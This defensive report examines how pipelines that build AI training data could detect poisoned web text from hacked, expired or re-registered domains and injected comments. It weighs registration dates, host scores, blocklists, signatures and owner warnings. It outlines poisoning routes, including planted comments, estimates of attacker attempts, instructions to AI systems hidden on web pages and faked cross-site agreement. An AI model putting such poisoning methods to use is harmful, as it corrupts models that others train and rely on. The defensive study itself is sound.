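| Snapshots of edited sites, such as Wikipedia | Collectors randomise the order or hold edits for review. Users accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. |
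| General web crawls | Users look for agreement between many sites and check the data for malicious or inaccurate material. |

NSA and its partners also recommend digitally signing datasets and every later revision, and keeping a signed record of changes that nobody can rewrite. This record resembles the public log that Carlini and colleagues propose, except that an organisation could keep it private. The agencies recognise that organisations may still need to delete old data.

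Most of the advice on web datasets follows the paper by Carlini and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence that the measures work. The agencies also describe the Wikipedia estimate as "as much as 6.5%", which sounds like an upper limit, but the researchers presented it as conservative.

If the images in Re-LAION-5B changed as often as those in CC3M did over five years, a maintainer who reviewed every changed file would have to examine about 3 billion pictures. Software would have to do nearly all of the review, and it would have the same trouble as a perceptual hash in separating harmless changes from malicious ones.

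The agencies concede that neither hashes nor trusted reviewers are available for general crawls. They advise organisations that cannot check such data properly to avoid it until a system for establishing trust exists. Few developers of large language models could follow this advice, because so much of their text comes from the web. The agencies call filtering malicious training data a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods.

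## Can a data pipeline tell that a site was hacked or changed hands?

A hash can show that a file has changed, but Common Crawl has no trusted originals to compare its pages with. A curation pipeline could instead judge the source of a page, for example by checking whether the domain has a new holder or whether anyone has reported the site as hacked. The table lists the main signals it could use.

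| Signal | Would catch | Would miss | Harmless material it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new registration | Expired domains under a new holder | Hacked sites and hijacked subdomains | Domains that changed hands honestly |
| A change since earlier crawls | New text on an old page | Old insertions, and pages with no earlier copy | Updated or redesigned pages |
| Malware and phishing lists | Sites that somebody has reported | Much SEO spam | Sites the owner has since cleaned |
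| The host's average quality | Hosts that are mostly spam | A few bad pages on a good host | Good pages on a poor host |
| Text in a comment section | Spam posted by visitors | Spam in the main article | Useful discussions |
| Lack of agreement between sites | Claims that appear on only one site | Campaigns that cover many sites | Local and specialist knowledge |

Many training pipelines already use blocklists, and researchers have tested host-level scores as a guide to quality. The registration signal seems to be the only one with a published test of whether it can detect changes of ownership in training data, and that test used images.

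### Registration records and earlier copies

Registration records can show when somebody last bought a domain. Carlini and colleagues used this date and changes in the images to search for attacks on CC3M. Two of the three domains they flagged had only lapsed temporarily, so a lapse can look like a sale.

The date could be more useful for text, because every page in a crawl has a capture date. If the museum's domain changed hands in 2024, a pipeline could keep the pages captured before then and examine the later ones, whereas a domain blocklist would remove them all. No published pipeline appears to separate a domain's pages by date in this way.

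Rejecting all text from re-registered domains would be simpler, but it would also discard text from legitimate new owners. Muzammil and colleagues found that only about one in seven of the re-registered domains they checked was malicious, though some of the rest had little text worth training on.

The holder's name is less reliable than the date. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) describes an attempt to list the domains that well-known brands own. For brands such as Cloudflare and Discord, a privacy service hid the holder's name, so the researchers could check only which registrar the brand used. When an intruder hacks the museum's server or takes over one of its subdomains, the domain's registration doesn't change.

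Comparing a page with its earlier copies could reveal some of these intrusions. Graf and colleagues propose flagging pages where new user-submitted text appears between crawls, though they did not test the idea. The check needs an earlier copy, and about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl were not in any earlier one. The check would also flag every page with an active discussion.

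An earlier copy of a page may already contain the inserted text. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on web pages, and many had been there for at least a year, so comparing only the last few crawls can miss old insertions.

A pipeline could also compare a page with the other pages on its site. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) looked for phishing pages on hacked websites by measuring how far each page's code and appearance differed from the rest of the site. On more than 5,500 pages from real compromised sites, the system detected over 99 per cent of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It still detected more than 70 per cent of phishing pages carefully designed to evade it.

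With those error rates, the system's warnings would be less reliable on a whole crawl, where hacked pages are presumably much rarer than in the test. Suppose one page in a thousand is hacked, and the system catches 99 per cent of hacked pages but wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. In a million pages, it would correctly flag 990 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be right. Nobody has tried the method on training data. It would also have little evidence to use on a re-registered domain, where the new holder may have replaced every page.

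### Malware and phishing lists

Security companies and search engines keep lists of dangerous sites, and some pipelines already block the addresses on them. The lists mostly exist to protect visitors, so they can leave out sites whose only problem is spam.

*Remedying Web Hijacking*, a 2016 study by Li, Ho and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, examined 760,935 hijacking incidents in Google's records from July 2014 to June 2015. Google's Safe Browsing system, which looks for pages that attack a visitor's computer, found 336,122 of them. A separate system, Search Quality, which looks for scams, cloaking and search spam, found the other 424,813. A pipeline that relied only on Safe Browsing would have missed 56 per cent of the incidents, including the kind most likely to add readable text to a page.

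Based on random samples that Google's analysts checked periodically, Li and colleagues estimated that both systems had almost no false alarms, but they did not know how many hacked sites the systems missed. Google (2023) reported that further training had made its spam-detection system ten times better at detecting hacked sites in 2022. This figure is relative to the system's earlier performance, so it doesn't show what share of hacked sites the system finds.

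A list of hacked sites also needs dates. In a typical week of the 2014–15 study, Search Quality detected about 9,000 newly hijacked sites and Safe Browsing about 5,800, so a list downloaded once would soon be out of date. A current list may also leave out a site that was hacked when the crawler visited but has since recovered.

### How well does a host predict its pages?

Instead of looking for hacking directly, a pipeline could score a whole host based on a few of its pages. Ostendorff tested how well this works in his October 2026 study for Common Crawl. He took about 3 million documents from 532,628 hosts and scored them with ten text classifiers, six for general quality and four for topics such as science and medicine. He then calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between hosts:

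ICC = variance between hosts ÷ (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

An ICC of 1 would mean that all the pages on a host had the same score, and 0 would mean that knowing the host didn't help predict a page's score. The ten classifiers had ICCs of 0.43 to 0.62, so roughly half the variation in scores was between hosts and the rest was between pages on the same host.

The quality of three sampled pages predicted the quality of a host's remaining pages moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Sampling five pages raised this to 0.57, and the gains levelled off at about 15 to 20 pages. In a simulation, one crawler sampled three pages from each host and then fully crawled the best hosts. It collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that crawled every host to the same depth. Ostendorff used pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and has not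 tried the method in a live crawl.

The scores measure how useful a text is likely to be for training, not whether an outsider wrote it. A small sample is also poor at finding a small intrusion. If a share f of a host's pages is spam, the chance that three randomly chosen pages are all clean is

(1 − f)³

The sample misses the problem 73 per cent of the time when a tenth of the museum's pages are spam, and 97 per cent of the time when 1 per cent are. If a crawler then crawled more of the museum's site because the sample looked clean, it would collect more of the spam than before.

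A score for a whole domain can also hide large differences between its subdomains. *Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler, built at IBM, that samples pages from a subdomain and then accepts or rejects all of it. In a test on mathematics, 28.5 per cent of pages on the chosen subdomains were good mathematical text, compared with 1.33 per cent on other subdomains of the same domains. A score for a university's main site is therefore a poor guide to a forgotten subdomain, the kind that groups such as Hazy Hawk take over. Scoring each subdomain separately doesn't solve the problem of sampling, though, because the crawler accepted a whole subdomain if 10 per cent of the sampled pages were good.

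### The trouble with reputation

Host scores generally work because a site's past is usually a fair guide to its present. They are less reliable for hacked and re-registered sites, because people often target sites with a good reputation. The crime group that Cisco Talos studied picked servers that had one, and buyers pay hundreds of dollars for an expired domain because other people linked to it under its former owner. A higher reputation score makes the museum's site more valuable to an intruder and makes a filter based on that score more likely to accept what the intruder writes.

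Reputation is also slow to change. Ostendorff found that hosts' positions in Common Crawl's link rankings barely move in 15 months, whereas a site's content can change in a day. He cites 2007 research in which Castillo and colleagues identified web spam more accurately with link patterns than with text alone, so links help find sites that spammers built. But the links to a hacked museum's site are still genuine after the break-in. For general crawls, Carlini and colleagues conclude that "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best".

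A pipeline can reduce the problem by using a site's reputation only to lower a page's chances of being included, never to excuse it from other checks. Casino text on the museum's site would then have to pass the same tests as casino text anywhere else. This wouldn't help with a well-written false article about local history.

### What search engines do

Search engines have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "expired domain abuse", the practice of buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little or no value to users. Its example is a former medical site that a buyer fills with low-quality casino pages. The policy allows a new, original site on an old domain if the site is made for people. A site that breaks the policy may rank lower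 or disappear from the results, and its owner can ask for a review if Google's staff imposed the penalty.

Google has a separate policy on hacked content, which covers new pages, hidden text and links in existing pages, malicious code and redirects. A third policy covers material that a site publishes for somebody else mainly to exploit the site's ranking. According to this policy, Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, has the same quality as the rest of its domain. When that looks wrong, a human reviewer may consider whether the page's design matches the rest of the site, whether its author is clear, and whether the same text appears elsewhere.

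In the European Economic Area, Google may treat the section as separate from the main site, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages on their own merits. A training pipeline could similarly score an unusual section of a site independently of the rest.

These rules are hard to copy directly because they depend on the publisher's purpose, which a crawler can't observe, and because Google combines automated systems with human review and appeals. Buyers were still turning expired domains into gambling sites in 2025, so the rules have not ended the trade. Outsiders can't tell whether the rules have reduced it without comparable figures from before March 2024.

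No published training pipeline appears to use signals like these, other than domain blocklists. The policies cover search results, and there is no public evidence on whether Google uses its records of hacked sites to select training data for its own models.

### Separating comments from articles

Some text written by outsiders is easy to locate, because comment systems mark where visitors' posts begin and end. Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software either remove comments before processing the page or filter them separately, for example by quality or age. In their sample, 85.2 per cent of pages with comments used WordPress, so rules for that one platform would cover most cases.

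Under Graf and colleagues' HALFLIFE method, if extraction removed nine tenths of the injected comments that now survive it, the overall chance of success on a randomly chosen page would fall from 0.13 to 0.013 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in a corpus would then need about 1.9 million attempts instead of 190,000. The team has not tested how accurately software could separate comments in practice.

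Removing all comments would also throw away good material. Forums consist almost entirely of visitors' posts, and the developers of Dolma 3 used explanations from a Reddit forum as examples of good text. Graf and colleagues propose a milder approach, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, which by their figures would affect about 0.8 per cent of a crawl. Neither approach would catch an intruder who edits the article itself.

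### Agreement between independent sites

Carlini and colleagues propose looking for agreement between websites, and compare this to the way a blockchain, a database shared among many computers, relies on agreement between its participants. Someone who controls enough of the websites or participants can produce a false agreement.

The number of sites matters less than whether they are independent, and a crawl doesn't record who controls them. A single operation such as Sable Squirrel can control thousands of domains. Carlini and colleagues suggest treating repetition across many sites as a sign of reliability, whereas Google's reviewers treat identical text on many sites as a possible sign of abuse. A pipeline can use both rules only if it can distinguish several people reporting the same fact from one person copying the same text. Carlini and colleagues note that the design would depend on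 how each developer processes the data.

### What a signature would prove

Signed provenance records would give a pipeline better evidence than a site's behaviour does. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches a record to a file, usually a picture, video or sound recording. The record can include who made the file and how they edited it. The publisher signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check whether the file or the record has changed since.

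Suppose the museum signed its photographs before it closed. A stranger who later bought the domain would not have the museum's key, so a replacement picture would have no signature or someone else's. A downloader who knew to expect the museum's signature could reject the replacement. But most files on the web are unsigned, so a missing signature is normally no reason for suspicion.

A hacked publisher is a harder case. If the museum's web server signs each new file automatically, an intruder who controls the server may be able to get false material signed. Keeping the key on a separate machine and having a person approve each file would make this more difficult, but would give the staff more work. Even then, the signature would only show who approved the file, and its content could still be false.

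The certificates that websites use for encrypted connections are even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for all the expired domains they bought, because a certificate proves only that someone controls the domain now, and the new owner does. No published study appears to have measured how much training data has signed provenance, or whether checking it would remove poisoned material.

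### Upkeep and warnings to owners

Owners can stop some of this material before a crawler arrives. They can install security updates, moderate comments, require an account to post and limit how often one person can post. An organisation that gives up a cloud service can delete the DNS record that points to it, which would have prevented the takeover of the CDC's subdomain. A museum that closes can keep renewing its domain or pass it to another institution, but this protects the domain only while somebody keeps paying for it. Nobody has measured how much any of these steps would reduce the spam in a training corpus.

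Many owners don't know that their site has been hacked. Li and colleagues cite a survey of more than 600 people whose websites had been hacked. Only 6 per cent had discovered the attack through their own monitoring. About half had learned of it when their browser displayed a warning about the site, but search spam often triggers no such warning.

In the 2014–15 data, 59.5 per cent of the sites that Google flagged were clean by the end of the study, and infections lasted a median of two months. That is long enough to overlap with about two of Common Crawl's monthly crawls. The clean-up rate depended on the kind of warning:

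| Warning | Sites cleaned up |
|---|---|
| Label in search results only | 43.4% |
| Label in search results and warning in the browser | 54.6% |
| Direct message to the owner | Over 75% |

Infections were also at least 62 per cent shorter when owners received direct messages, but this was not a randomised experiment. When Safe Browsing flagged a site, Google also emailed the administrator named in the domain's registration records, but the direct messages in the table went only to owners who had registered with Google's service for website managers. These owners may have been more attentive than others. Li and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing them with registered owners who had received no message.

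More than 12 per cent of sites were hijacked again within 30 days of being cleaned up, which suggests that their owners had removed the spam without fixing the vulnerability that let the intruder in.

In a newer randomised experiment on notification, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (*I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, 2026) studied 581 hacked German websites that sent some visitors from search engines to fake pharmacies or casinos. They varied the sender of the warning (a university, a hosting company or the federal government's computer emergency team) and whether it mentioned technical consequences, damage to the site's reputation or neither. Any warning led to more repairs than none, but the sender and wording made no significant difference.

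Even so, 58 per cent of the notified sites remained unrepaired. Hennig and colleagues interviewed 42 of the owners who had not acted, and many had overlooked the message or taken it for spam. The result is not directly comparable with Google's, because the attacks and the methods of contact differed. It does suggest that warnings are worth sending but will leave many hacked sites online.

Warnings are even less use for abandoned domains, which may have no one left to read them.

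### What strict filtering would cost

A pipeline could avoid most of these problems by accepting only large, well-maintained sites, but it would lose a lot of good text. Ostendorff found that the hosts Common Crawl had covered least tended to have the highest share of good pages, with a median of about 20 per cent compared with 4 per cent on hosts it had crawled almost completely. He estimates that one crawl in 2024 missed 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had, assuming they resembled the pages it fetched from the same hosts. Many were on regional news sites and scholarly repositories.

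Filtering by links also narrows the range of countries covered. In one simulation, a crawler with room for a tenth of the pages covered 422 domain endings, such as .uk or .sk, when it chose hosts at random, but only 223 when it started with the best-connected hosts.

Classifiers differ in how they score non-English websites. One that Ostendorff tested gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.37 and English hosts 0.49, while another strongly favoured non-English hosts. Developers trained both mainly on English examples, so neither reliably measures the quality of a Slovak or Thai website. A strict threshold could therefore remove many of the websites in a language, or keep nearly all of them, for reasons unrelated to hacking.

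But smaller sites and languages also need more protection. In Google's data, popular hacked sites were three times as likely as unpopular ones to be clean again within 14 days. Graf and colleagues warn that when a language has little text online, an attacker can more easily supply a large share of it. Removing doubtful sites in such a language leaves less genuine text to outweigh any poison that gets through.

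Ostendorff suggests that a crawler could reserve part of its capacity for hosts that score badly and monitor how well it covers different languages, though he has not tested this. A pipeline could also send doubtful pages to a reviewer who reads the language instead of deleting them automatically. This would be practical for a few thousand pages, but not for the hundreds of millions that a large crawl might flag.
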